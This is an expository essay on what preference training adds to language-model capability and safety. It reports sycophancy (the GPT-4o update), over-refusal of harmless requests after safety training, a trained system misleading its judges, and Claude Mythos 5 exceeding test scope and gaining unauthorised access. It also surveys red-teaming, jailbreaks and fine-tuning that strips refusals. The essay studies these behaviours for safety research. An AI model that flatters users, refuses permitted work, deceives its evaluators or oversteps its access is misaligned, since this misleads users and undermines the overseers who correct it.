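A higher score after training can mean that the model has learned something new, or that it now uses what it had already learned. Bai and colleagues called the question of which it is "subtle, perhaps ill-defined". To make it more precise, they suggested that training may only refocus existing behaviour as long as the preference score rises in proportion to the square root of the divergence from the starting model. This relation held for much of the training, so quadrupling the divergence doubled the gain. Small adjustments would produce this pattern, since a change of size x raises the score roughly in proportion to x and the divergence in proportion to x². They did not check whether new skills appear when the relation breaks down.

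More direct evidence comes from giving the base model a few solved examples. If it then matches the trained model's score, the training need not have added any ability. By this standard, the Anthropic assistants showed little new ability. Bai and colleagues wrote that a truly helpful model should do as well without examples as an unaligned model does with them, and that their models fell very far short of this. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, HH training closed a bit less than half of the gap between the base model's scores with and without examples.

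However, a base model's few-shot score is only a lower bound on its ability, because a better prompt might raise it. On RTE, for example, InstructGPT scored 76.5 with solved examples in the prompt, and GPT-3 scored 61.4. Part of that gap is probably ability that GPT-3 already had and the examples didn't bring out. A smaller version of GPT-3, with 6 billion parameters, scored 68.2 on the same test, and the full-sized model was presumably capable of at least that much.

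Researchers can also let the base model try each question many times. If a model solves a question with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose that training raises a model's chance of solving a question in one attempt from 5% to 50%. With 100 attempts, the base model would succeed 99.4% of the time, almost matching the trained model. But if the base model can't solve the question at all, its score stays at zero however often it tries. A gap that closes with more attempts therefore suggests that the base model already had the ability, while a gap that stays open may mean that training added it.

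On HumanEval, the HH-trained model still led at 100 attempts. The prompted model did even better, which weakens what would otherwise be the best evidence for new ability in Bai and colleagues' study. A hundred attempts is also a small number, because a question that the base model solves once in a thousand tries would have a pass@100 of under 10%, which is hard to distinguish from having no ability.

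The same method works for helpfulness. Bai and colleagues had a model not trained with reinforcement learning write 64 responses to each request, and showed people the one that the preference model scored highest. The best assistants they trained with reinforcement learning did about as well or better, though the team called the comparison very rough. So for a typical request, 64 ordinary attempts probably included a response nearly as good as the trained assistant's. Training made responses of that quality usual, which is very useful to a user who wants one answer and has no preference model to pick the best of 64.

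Finally, one can train the base model on very few examples. If it improves a lot, most of what it now knows can't have come from those examples. For *LIMA*, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 carefully chosen requests and answers, with no preference model or reinforcement learning. People judged its responses equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. *LIMA* proposes that a model learns almost all its knowledge and ability from predicting text, and that alignment training mainly teaches it which style to answer in. Preference ratings are a weak test of that proposal, because people rate style as well as substance.

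Later work used harder tests. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared an ordinary assistant, Qwen-32B-instruct, with s1.1-32B, a version trained on about 1,000 worked solutions. The score on AIME24, a mathematics competition, rose from 16.7% to 40%, and the score on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, rose from 40.4% to 58.6%. A thousand solutions can't teach a model that much science, so the training must mostly have got the model to work through problems at length with knowledge it already had. Drawing out existing ability can therefore still produce very large gains.

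Some researchers have extended this conclusion to reinforcement learning in general. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) cites studies by Yue and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues as evidence that reinforcement learning redistributes the use of existing capabilities rather than creating new ones. According to the paper, Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning adjusts how a model uses reasoning abilities from its original training, and Wen and colleagues found that it makes reasoning more stable. Those studies examined training for reasoning, so they apply to HH training only by analogy.

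The general claim also risks being true by definition. A language model gives almost any text at least a tiny probability, so all training "redistributes" probability in some sense. If a base model would need a billion attempts to find a solution and the trained model finds it on the first, whether the ability is new makes little practical difference. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluation and safety, finds some support, in selected models, for the idea that later training changes behaviour such as refusals more readily than knowledge and reasoning. But it concludes that this does not establish that such training affects only style.

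The case that training added little new capability is stronger for the 2022 helpful and harmless (HH) training than for reinforcement learning in general. The improvement in test scores was modest and mostly disappeared in few-shot tests, and a prompt matched it on coding.

### Good news or a side effect

Bai and colleagues headed their results with the claim that aligning models came at "essentially no cost to performance". They argued that there was little reason to deploy unaligned models, because aligned models were also more capable. They described aligned behaviour as "just another capability" that large models could learn alongside the rest.

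The safety-capabilities test counts the same bonus against the method and a tax in its favour. On capability alone, InstructGPT would therefore have done better on the test before Ouyang and colleagues repaired its scores than afterwards. The stricter version of the test asks for almost no change in capability. Restoring a lost score to its original level meets that requirement, so the repair counts against InstructGPT only where scores rose above that level, as on HellaSwag and RTE.

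The size of the externality depends on how the base model is prompted. HH training brought a real gain over a base model given only the question, but little or none over the same model given a good prompt. The first comparison is more relevant to what ordinary users can do with an assistant, since few of them will write 14 sample conversations first. The second is more relevant to the most that a skilled and determined person could get out of a model. HH training probably did little to raise that maximum, which may matter more for dangerous uses of AI.

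A safety researcher might say that ability shouldn't count as an externality if training only draws it out of a model, because anyone could have got it with a prompt. This is reasonable for coding in 2022, because Askell and colleagues had already published the prompt. It is less convincing for the worked solutions that improved Qwen, because nobody knew beforehand that the model had so much ability to draw out.

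### What safety training costs reasoning models

Since late 2024, developers have trained models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Safety training can disrupt this skill. Huang and colleagues trained s1.1-32B on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. The refusals followed a short, fixed thought in one version, called DirectRefusal, and a long chain of reasoning in the other, which used a dataset called SafeChain. The accuracy figures are averages over AIME24, GPQA and MATH500, another set of mathematics problems.

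| Stage of training | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers to harmful questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model scoring lower than it had before reasoning training. Its short, fixed thoughts probably taught the model to answer without thinking first, whatever the question. SafeChain removed about half of the harmful answers and lowered the model's score by 7 points. AIME24 has only 30 questions, so each one is worth more than 3 points, but scores fell on all three tests.

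Two other reasoning models with the same origin also lost accuracy on GPQA. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost only 1 point with SafeChain. Huang and colleagues suspected that the loss was small because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain answers, so they resembled what the model would have written anyway. LIMO-32B lost 8 points with SafeChain and became no safer, with its rate of harmful answers going from 29.5% to 30.5%.

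Researchers disagree about whether such losses are unavoidable. SafeChain's developers had reported that it improved reasoning on some tests, but Huang and colleagues could not confirm this. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as "inevitably" sacrificing general performance. It cites Lin and colleagues, who found that RLHF made models somewhat worse at translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Combining models from before and after training reduced the loss most, but did not fully remove it. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends measuring safety and usefulness together, without assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

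*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several attempts to reduce the loss. One freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning during safety training. Another study found a better trade-off with shorter chains of reasoning in the safety data. But DirectRefusal's short thoughts did damage, so length by itself is probably not what matters.

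*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent measurements. It applied five existing methods of safety training to DeepSeek reasoning models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and averaged each model's scores on five tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The average fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of method and model, by as much as 9 points, and rose by a tenth of a point in the other. With PPO, the algorithm OpenAI used for InstructGPT, and a reward that only judged whether a response was safe, the three models lost between 1.1 and 3.4 points.

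Sun and colleagues' own method trains on safety and reasoning problems at the same time and compares the changes that each would make to the model's parameters. If the two changes conflict, the method removes the part of the safety change that would undo reasoning:

corrected safety change = s − (min(0, s·r) / ‖r‖²) × r

Here s is the direction of change that improves safety, and r is the direction that improves reasoning. The product s·r is negative when the two conflict. In a model with two parameters, if r is (1, 0) and s is (−3, 4), then s·r is −3 and the corrected change is (0, 4). The method drops the −3, which would have moved the model directly away from better reasoning, and keeps the 4. If the two directions don't conflict, the method leaves the safety change as it was.

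With this method, the three models' average scores changed by +1.5, −0.7 and +0.5 points. The 7-billion-parameter model's average safety score rose from 44 to 93. Sun and colleagues write that they have effectively eliminated the safety tax, which is nearly true of the averages. But the 7-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. The full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, fell from 86.6% to 85.3% on MMLU after they applied the method. The mathematical argument that the method protects reasoning holds only for small steps and for the kinds of problem in the training data.

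The result also depends on the reasoning problems that the method mixes in. Without them, the 7-billion-parameter model lost another 2.5 points on mathematics and 3.6 on coding. OpenAI used a similar remedy for InstructGPT, continuing to train the old skill while adding the new one. A final score close to the original may therefore combine a loss from safety training with a gain from extra training on the old skill.

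Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests it could have answered well, a loss to users that tests of mathematics and coding can't detect. Before safety training, the DeepSeek model refused about 5% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Sun and colleagues' method raised this to 48%, and adding harmless requests to the training brought it down to 22%.

These results are compatible with the bonus that Bai and colleagues found, because Qwen-32B-instruct could already follow instructions before anyone trained it to reason or refuse. It had probably already gained most of what a base model gains from learning to answer the question it is asked. The later experiments mainly measure how much capability a model loses when it is trained to refuse with written examples or automated judgments of safety. HH training combined refusals with a larger amount of helpfulness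 training, so its overall effect could be positive even if the harmlessness part reduced capability.

It is unknown whether the bonus still appears in the leading assistants of late 2026. DeepSeek released R1, the largest model in these experiments, in January 2025. A proper comparison would need a current model with and without its preference training, and companies that sell access to closed models don't usually offer the version without it. Developers have also made the effect harder to isolate. DeepSeek, for example, gave R1 a second stage of reinforcement learning meant to make it more helpful and harmless while also improving its reasoning. If scores rise after a stage like that, the reasoning practice may be the cause.

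## What does preference training add to safety?

Harmlessness data makes a model much harder to provoke into harmful responses, while helpfulness data on its own makes a model easier to misuse. Helpful and harmless (HH) training uses both, so its effect on safety depends partly on the model used for comparison. It also depends on how well the improvement holds up after further training or on different kinds of tasks.

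### The choice of baseline

Suppose a developer trains a helpful-only model and an HH model from the same base model, then scores all three for capability and harmlessness. The figures below are invented and assume a trendline slope of 0.5, but the directions of change match the published results.

| Comparison | Capability change (ΔC) | Safety change (ΔS) | Differential progress (D) |
|---|---|---|---|
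| Helpful-only model against base model | +6 | −10 | −13 |
| HH-trained model against helpful-only model | −1 | +30 | +30.5 |
| HH-trained model against base model | +5 | +20 | +17.5 |

HH training passes the basic safety-capabilities test against both the base model and the helpful-only model, but it passes the stricter version only against the helpful-only model. The last row is the sum of the two above it, so in this example harmlessness training produces all of the safety gain and also makes up for the safety lost in helpfulness training.

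The evidence for these directions comes mostly from Anthropic. Bai and colleagues found that models trained only to be helpful became easier to use for harmful ends. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper that started from a helpful-only model, describes the model trained to be both helpful and harmless as significantly more harmless than the helpful-only one. But harmlessness training also made the model less helpful. Crowdworkers preferred the helpful-only model when they judged helpfulness alone.

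Harmlessness training may reduce helpfulness only slightly, and the reduction didn't appear in every comparison. Bai and colleagues hired professional writers to compose ideal assistant responses, and asked crowdworkers to compare these with the models' responses. The workers chose the helpful-only model's response over the writer's 51% of the time, and chose the response from the model trained to be both helpful and harmless 56% of the time. The team thought the models' ranking reversed here because the writers' prompts differed from the workers' usual conversations and were rarely adversarial.

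The most sensible baseline is the model a developer would otherwise have released. Before 2022, that could have been a base model with a good prompt. After OpenAI made InstructGPT its default model, customers could expect a model to follow instructions. A company that skipped harmlessness training would then probably have sold something close to a helpful-only model. The second row is therefore the relevant one for a company deciding whether to add harmlessness training.

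For researchers deciding whether to develop and publish preference training at all, the first row also matters, because other people can use the method for helpfulness alone or even to produce harm. Bai and colleagues point out that anyone who can train a model to be harmless can train it to be harmful by reversing the sign of the reward. Researchers training GPT-2 on human preferences once did this by accident, and the bug produced a model that wrote natural-sounding text with a negative tone.

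The invented safety score counts only harmlessness, but a model that misunderstands its instructions can also do damage, and Askell and colleagues include helpfulness in their definition of alignment. If the score included following the user's intentions, the helpful-only model might look safer than the base model. But the same improvement would then count as both safety and capability, since Hendrycks and Mazeika list following clear instructions as a general capability.

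### How hard the models are to provoke

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, compared HH-trained models with base models under attack. They paid 324 crowdworkers to try to make an assistant say harmful things, and collected 38,961 attempts. Workers did not know which of four kinds of model they were talking to:

- a base model with one sample conversation in its prompt;
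- a base model with Askell and colleagues' prompt of 14 sample conversations;
- a model of the second kind that wrote 16 responses each time, of which the worker saw the two that a preference model rated least harmful;
- an HH-trained model.

Each kind came in sizes of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. After each conversation, the workers rated their own success from 0 to 4, and a preference model scored how harmful the assistant's responses had been.

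The HH-trained models became significantly harder to provoke as they grew, while the other three kinds showed no trend with size. Larger base models are more capable, but here they were no more resistant to attack, so the slope β in the safety-capabilities test is close to zero on this measure. Nearly all of the improvement from HH training therefore counts as differential progress. HH training also made the trendline steeper, because the larger models gained more from it.

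Prompting the base model with 14 sample conversations did not make it significantly more resistant to attack, although a similar prompt did slightly better than HH training on coding. This suggests that the training added more to safety than to the capabilities a skilled user could already get with a prompt. The result also shows the value of testing with people who are trying to cause trouble, because the prompt had looked like an effective safety measure in Anthropic's earlier tests with fixed questions.

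These results have several limitations. Selecting the least harmful of 16 responses protected models of every size better than HH training did, but these models tended to avoid harm by being evasive, and an assistant that refused every request would get a perfect score. The attackers also resembled those the models had learned from, since both the HH training and the selection of responses relied on earlier attacks from the same project, and about 50 workers made roughly 80% of all the attempts. Because the study had no helpful-only model, it can't separate the effects of the helpfulness data from those of the harmlessness data.

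Some of the protection doesn't require preference training. Bai and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests by measuring how much a model's internal activity differed from its activity on ordinary requests for help. The best detector reached an AUROC of about 85% without seeing any harmful examples and 94% with ten. Even a model with 13 million parameters reached 86% with ten examples.

Recognising a harmful request is fairly easy. The team hoped for an assistant that could also do the harder job of explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps talking the person out of it. They called this "hostage negotiation", but their harmlessness data contained few examples of it.

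### Why helpfulness and harmlessness conflict

A preference model trained only on helpfulness data does worse than chance on harmlessness data, and vice versa. This happens because helpfulness data favours responses that comply with harmful requests, while harmlessness data favours responses that decline them.

Larger preference models handle the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness better. Bai and colleagues trained models on 42,000 comparisons at a time, varying the share of harmlessness data from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points, and found that the exact mixture affected large models less. In another experiment, multiplying the weight of the harmlessness data by ten reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion. They suggested that large models are better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones,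 and so at applying the right standard.

According to that explanation, some harmlessness comes from capability, because a more capable model can refuse dangerous requests without also refusing innocent ones that resemble them. The slope β is probably positive for this part of safety, unlike for resistance to provocation, where larger base models did no better than small ones.

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, repeated the comparison with newer tests. They trained 54 small preference models on helpfulness data, harmlessness data or both, all from the HH dataset. The table shows how often the models gave the higher score to the correct response in a pair, so guessing would give 50%. XSTest includes both harmless requests that sound dangerous and requests that are dangerous.

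| Correct response | Helpfulness data only | Harmlessness data only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a dangerous request | 0.2% | 95.8% | 41.6% |
| Refuse an offensive request | 18.7% | 99.0% | 87.0% |
| Refuse a harmful XSTest request | 11.5% | 98.7% | 86.1% |
| Answer a harmless XSTest request | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |

The models trained only on helpfulness data almost always preferred the response that assisted with a dangerous request. Those trained only on harmlessness data rejected nearly everything that sounded dangerous, including innocent requests. Models trained on both reached a reasonable compromise on three of the four tests, but they still scored below chance on dangerous requests. This may be partly because these models were far smaller than Anthropic's largest.

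To find out where the conflict arises, Tanwar and Atanasova identified the neurons most active on each kind of data. About half of these neurons were the same for both goals, compared with the 30% expected by chance. In models trained on both kinds of data, switching off the shared neurons lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests. The researchers then replaced the activity of those neurons with activity copied from a model trained only for helpfulness or only for harmlessness. On harmlessness tests, the two replacements tended to push the model in opposite directions. The two goals seem to compete for the same parts of a small network, which fits the finding that the conflict affects larger networks less.

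A developer who gives harmlessness too much weight gets an overcautious assistant. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) compares several ways of balancing helpfulness and harmlessness, and suggests that RLHF methods can become too conservative because they over-optimise for harmlessness. Capability scores alone would not reveal this problem.

### How easily refusals disappear

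A safety score applies only to the model as tested, because later training can change how the model behaves. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, for example, reasoning training more than tripled Qwen-32B-instruct's rate of harmful answers, even though the training had nothing to do with harmful requests.

Other researchers have found the same weakness in different models. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) reported that a small amount of further training could remove most of a model's refusals. Training on ordinary, harmless data also weakened them, though less. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) offered a partial explanation: safety training mostly changes how a response begins and has much less effect on the rest.

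Further training can remove a model's refusals, and how much this matters depends on who controls the model. A company that keeps its model's parameters private can retest the model after each change and limit what customers do to it. Once a developer publishes the parameters, anyone with modest resources can train the model further. The safety gain from harmlessness training may then be temporary, while any capability gain is likely to remain, because people who remove the refusals usually want to keep the model useful.

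Users can sometimes get past refusals without retraining the model. Casper, Davies and colleagues noted in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) that RLHF had not made models robust to "jailbreaking", which means wording requests so that a model ignores its restrictions. Bai and colleagues had acknowledged that they studied average behaviour and not the worst case, which matters more when a single harmful answer could do great damage.

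They also worried that their training aligned models only "on the surface", and one of their measurements supports this. HH training made models write more positively about every racial and religious group the team tested. But when the team measured how strongly models associated 76 occupations with men or women, the trained assistants' biases closely followed those of the underlying language model.

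### Sycophancy

Preference training can also cause harm by making an assistant sycophantic, which means it tells people what they want to hear. It might agree with a mistaken opinion or praise a bad plan. People like agreement, so a preference model that predicts their choices may learn to reward it.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined the helpfulness comparisons in the HH dataset and found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which response a worker would choose. They also tested the preference model used to train Claude 2 on common misconceptions. It usually favoured a helpful correction over a sycophantic answer, but for the most difficult misconceptions it favoured the sycophantic answer almost half the time.

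People who compare responses can reward falsehoods without wanting to. Workers comparing responses for Bai and colleagues often preferred ones with broken web links, despite their instructions about honesty. The team's preference model likewise scored a detailed but inaccurate account of how American presidential elections work much higher than an honest admission of ignorance.

More recent tests suggest that the weakness comes particularly from the helpfulness data. Tanwar and Atanasova used pairs in which one response follows the instruction and the other only looks better. Preference models trained only on helpfulness data chose correctly in 21% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of pair, while those trained only on harmlessness data did so in 64% to 74%. They conclude that harmlessness training makes a preference model more robust to superficially helpful answers. But the harmlessness-only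 models may simply have learned to prefer whatever looks less helpful, since they chose the better response less than 18% of the time on two sets of ordinary comparisons.

The best-known case of sycophancy in a product came from OpenAI. On 25 April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, which weakened the influence of the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

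The usual checks did not stop the release. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results, and its tests for deciding whether a model was ready did not include one for sycophancy. The episode shows how a change can raise user approval while reducing safety, and a developer that measures alignment by approval won't notice the reduction.

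OpenAI has since made some progress on sycophancy. *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) reports that sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6% on prompts designed to elicit them. But developers still have an incentive to train sycophantic models, because users prefer them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, and that participants rated sycophantic responses as better and were more willing to use the model again.

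It is not clear how much of the sycophancy preference training causes. Casper and colleagues point out that base models can be sycophantic too, and that larger models can be more so. They read the early evidence as showing that RLHF had not solved the problem and sometimes made it worse. For the safety-capabilities test, a single harmlessness score therefore leaves out part of what the training does, since a model could become better at refusing dangerous requests but worse at telling users they are wrong.

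### What has changed since 2023

Casper and colleagues divided the problems with RLHF into those that better practice could solve and "fundamental" ones that would require a different method or additional protection. Their survey is now old as a description of the field, but its list of problems is useful for checking later progress.

People who give feedback get tired, make mistakes and bring their own biases, and being paid per comparison encourages them to hurry. Developers now rely on them less. *Constitutional AI* showed how to get feedback on harmlessness from an AI system, and several of the safety methods that Sun and colleagues tested use automated judgments. This reduces fatigue and cost, but an automated judge can also be biased, and it may apply its biases more consistently than a group of people would.

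One fundamental problem is that people can't judge difficult work reliably. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. Developers can avoid this problem in mathematics and programming by having a computer check the answer and provide the reward. This is much harder to do for advice, research judgment or ethics, where persuasive mistakes are also hardest to notice.

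Another fundamental problem is that a model can learn to mislead the people who judge it. The survey describes an experiment in which researchers trained a robotic hand to grasp an object, using feedback based on flat images. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked the same as grasping it. Tests for sycophancy can catch the conversational version of this, but only in the situations they cover.

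Developers have responded to jailbreaking partly by adding protections outside the model. Anthropic, for instance, releases its public models with separate safeguards against cyberattacks. This follows the survey's advice to use several overlapping safety measures. It also makes the contribution of preference training harder to measure, because a released product's safety record also reflects the other safeguards.

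### Evidence from the newest models

Tests without those safeguards show the model's own behaviour more clearly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an evaluation in which the UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model's cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

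Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident, and three others in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to computer systems, to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The 2022 harmlessness data mainly taught models to refuse obviously harmful requests, and neither problem is a failure to do that. A model can be very good at refusing to help a bank robber and still cause harm while doing a legitimate job. Mythos 5 went through far more training than the 2022 procedure, so the incidents don't show which part of its training was at fault.

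Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) addresses the larger question of whether the company's models might cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. Anthropic considers the models unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. It also considers severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected very unlikely, partly because of how it trains and tests the models, and it expects its safeguards to prevent much of the harm that misalignment could otherwise cause.

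In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed that the risk was probably low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was relatively light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but made no redactions.

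The review concerns catastrophic harm, so it doesn't contradict the evidence that harmlessness training makes models refuse more harmful requests. But it suggests that the slope β is negative for this kind of risk, because a model that is safe only because it lacks ability becomes more dangerous as it improves. If the slope were −0.5, to invent a number, a ten-point gain in capability would lower safety by five points by default. Training that kept safety constant would then count as five points of differential progress. That would be valuable, but METR's reviewers did not find enough evidence to be confident that current alignment training could do it.

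## Do safety benchmarks measure anything besides capability?

Some safety benchmarks rank models in almost the same order as tests of knowledge and reasoning, while others rank them very differently. (A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results.) This matters for the safety-capabilities test, which depends on how much safety improves with capability by default. In *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren, Steven Basart and ten colleagues, including Hendrycks and Mazeika, compared dozens of safety scores with capability across models and concluded that around half of the benchmarks were closely tied to capability.

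### The origin of the term

The word "safetywashing" is modeled on "greenwashing", which means misleading people into thinking a company or product is good for the environment. Adam Scholl helped spread it in July 2022 with a short forum post, also titled *Safetywashing*, although one reader remembered hearing it often in AI ethics work in 2018. Hendrycks commented that safetywashing was the reason for introducing the x-risk sheet.

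Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean treating a technique as safety research when it doesn't improve safety more than it improves other properties. This can happen without deceit, as when a paper passes as safety work simply because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher wrote it. Companies may also try to look responsible by reporting safety scores that rise with capability, and researchers may describe capability work as safety work to win grants. The paper gives no figures on how common any of this is.

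The comparison with greenwashing is imperfect because a company's emissions can be measured, while researchers have no agreed measure of AI safety. An accusation of safetywashing may therefore only express a disagreement about which safety problems matter. Ren and colleagues wanted stronger evidence. They list verbal arguments for and against several areas of safety research, call these arguments "dubious", and measure correlations instead.

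### How to calculate a capabilities correlation

The team studied 26 chat models, which have had further training to follow instructions and hold conversations, and 27 base models. All had public parameters, and the largest had 180 billion. For each group, the calculation has four steps:

1. Give every model 12 capability tests, such as MMLU, HellaSwag and GSM8K (mathematics word problems). Arrange the scores in a matrix with a row for each model and a column for each test.
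2. Rescale each column to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no test counts for more just because its scores are more spread out.
3. Find the first principal component. This is the weighted sum of the tests that varies most between models, with weights whose squares add up to 1. A model's value on this sum is its capabilities score.
4. Rank the models by capabilities score and by their score on a safety benchmark, where higher always means safer. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is the capabilities correlation. It is 100% if the order is the same and −100% if it is reversed.

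The first principal component accounted for 70.8% of the variance in the chat models' scores on the 12 tests and 78.3% in the base models'. A single number per model therefore captures most, but not all, of the differences in their scores.

An example with five invented models and only two capability tests shows the arithmetic.

| Invented model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Capabilities score | Truthfulness | Jailbreak resistance |
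|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | −1.5 | 30 | 70 |
| B | 50 | 30 | −0.5 | 45 | 90 |
| C | 60 | 10 | −1.0 | 35 | 80 |
| D | 70 | 40 | +1.0 | 65 | 60 |
| E | 80 | 50 | +2.0 | 60 | 75 |

Both capability tests have a standard deviation of about 14.1 points. Model A is 20 points below average on knowledge and 10 below on mathematics, so its rescaled scores are −1.41 and −0.71. The first principal component of two positively correlated tests always weights them equally, at about 0.71 each. Model A's capabilities score is therefore 0.71 × (−1.41 − 0.71) ≈ −1.5. The component captures 85% of the variance in this example.

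When no two models tie, the Spearman correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. From least to most capable, the order is A, C, B, D, E. The truthfulness test gives the same order except that D and E swap places, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 90%. On jailbreak resistance, the order from worst to best is D, A, E, C, B. Here Σd² is 22 and the correlation is −10%. A developer who simply trained a bigger model could expect a better truthfulness score, but not better jailbreak resistance.

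Ren and colleagues decided what counts as a high correlation by looking at tests that people already regard as similar. Scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. In chat models, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. The team called anything below 40% low, a cutoff based on judgment rather than on a calculation in the paper.

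They also correlated safety scores with training compute for the 21 chat models where they could estimate it. These correlations were usually similar to those with capability. MT-Bench, a conversation test, had a correlation of 79.8% with compute and 78.7% with capability.

### Which benchmarks follow capability

The table gives the capabilities correlations for selected benchmarks. For the two calibration metrics, Ren and colleagues used MMLU accuracy instead of the capabilities score.

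| Benchmark | What it tests | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, as judged by a language model | 78.7% | 64.2% |
| Chatbot Arena | Which of two anonymous models users prefer | 62.1% | – |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% | 70.3% |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 69.7% |
| GPQA | Very difficult science questions | 77.7% | 80.4% |
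| Calibration by Brier score | Accuracy and confidence together | 95.5% | 98.6% |
| Calibration by RMS error | Whether confidence matches accuracy | 20.1% | 2.5% |
| Discrim-Eval | Discrimination in decisions such as loans | 33.2% | 14.1% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −65.6% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding unethical behaviour in text games | −49.9% | −48.3% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | Refusing harmful requests under attack | −31.4% | −79.2% |
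| Jailbreaks written by a model (TAP) | The same | −42.8% | −78.7% |
| Jailbreaks found by optimisation (GCG) | The same | −28.4% | −61.5% |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −88.6% | −90.6% |

The benchmarks closest to helpfulness training are MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, because both measure which responses people prefer. Their high correlations with the capabilities score support the argument from 2022 that people prefer smarter models. Chatbot Arena's correlation was slightly higher than the 61.5% for MATH, a competition mathematics test that contributed to the score, so by this measure Chatbot Arena is as much a test of capability as MATH is.

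The jailbreak tests are closer to harmlessness training, and chat models' scores on them do not improve with capability. Better jailbreak resistance therefore probably needs some other explanation, whereas better scores on helpfulness tests could easily come from a more capable model.

Scores on ETHICS rose steeply with capability, so the concern about a steep trendline was justified. This result is awkward for the proposal to train on moral values instead of task preferences, which Hendrycks, who led the work on ETHICS, has promoted. More capable models did worse on MACHIAVELLI, which tests moral behaviour, though scores on it varied little between models.

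GPQA appears in the table because researchers have used it to study scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems on work that people can't easily check. Its creators chose difficult science questions so that researchers could study how experts might get reliable answers from a more knowledgeable AI system. A higher score by an AI system working alone doesn't show progress on that problem, so Ren and colleagues' view that GPQA is a capability test is hard to dispute.

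WMDP shows that a benchmark can measure capability even if its scores are negatively correlated with capability. It is a multiple-choice test of knowledge about biology, chemistry and computer security that could help someone build weapons, and models that know less get higher safety scores. Its correlation of −88.6% is almost as informative about a model's capability as one of +88.6% would be, because that depends on the size of the correlation rather than its sign. But because the sign is negative, a developer can't raise the score by making a model more capable, so the benchmark is hard to use for safetywashing.

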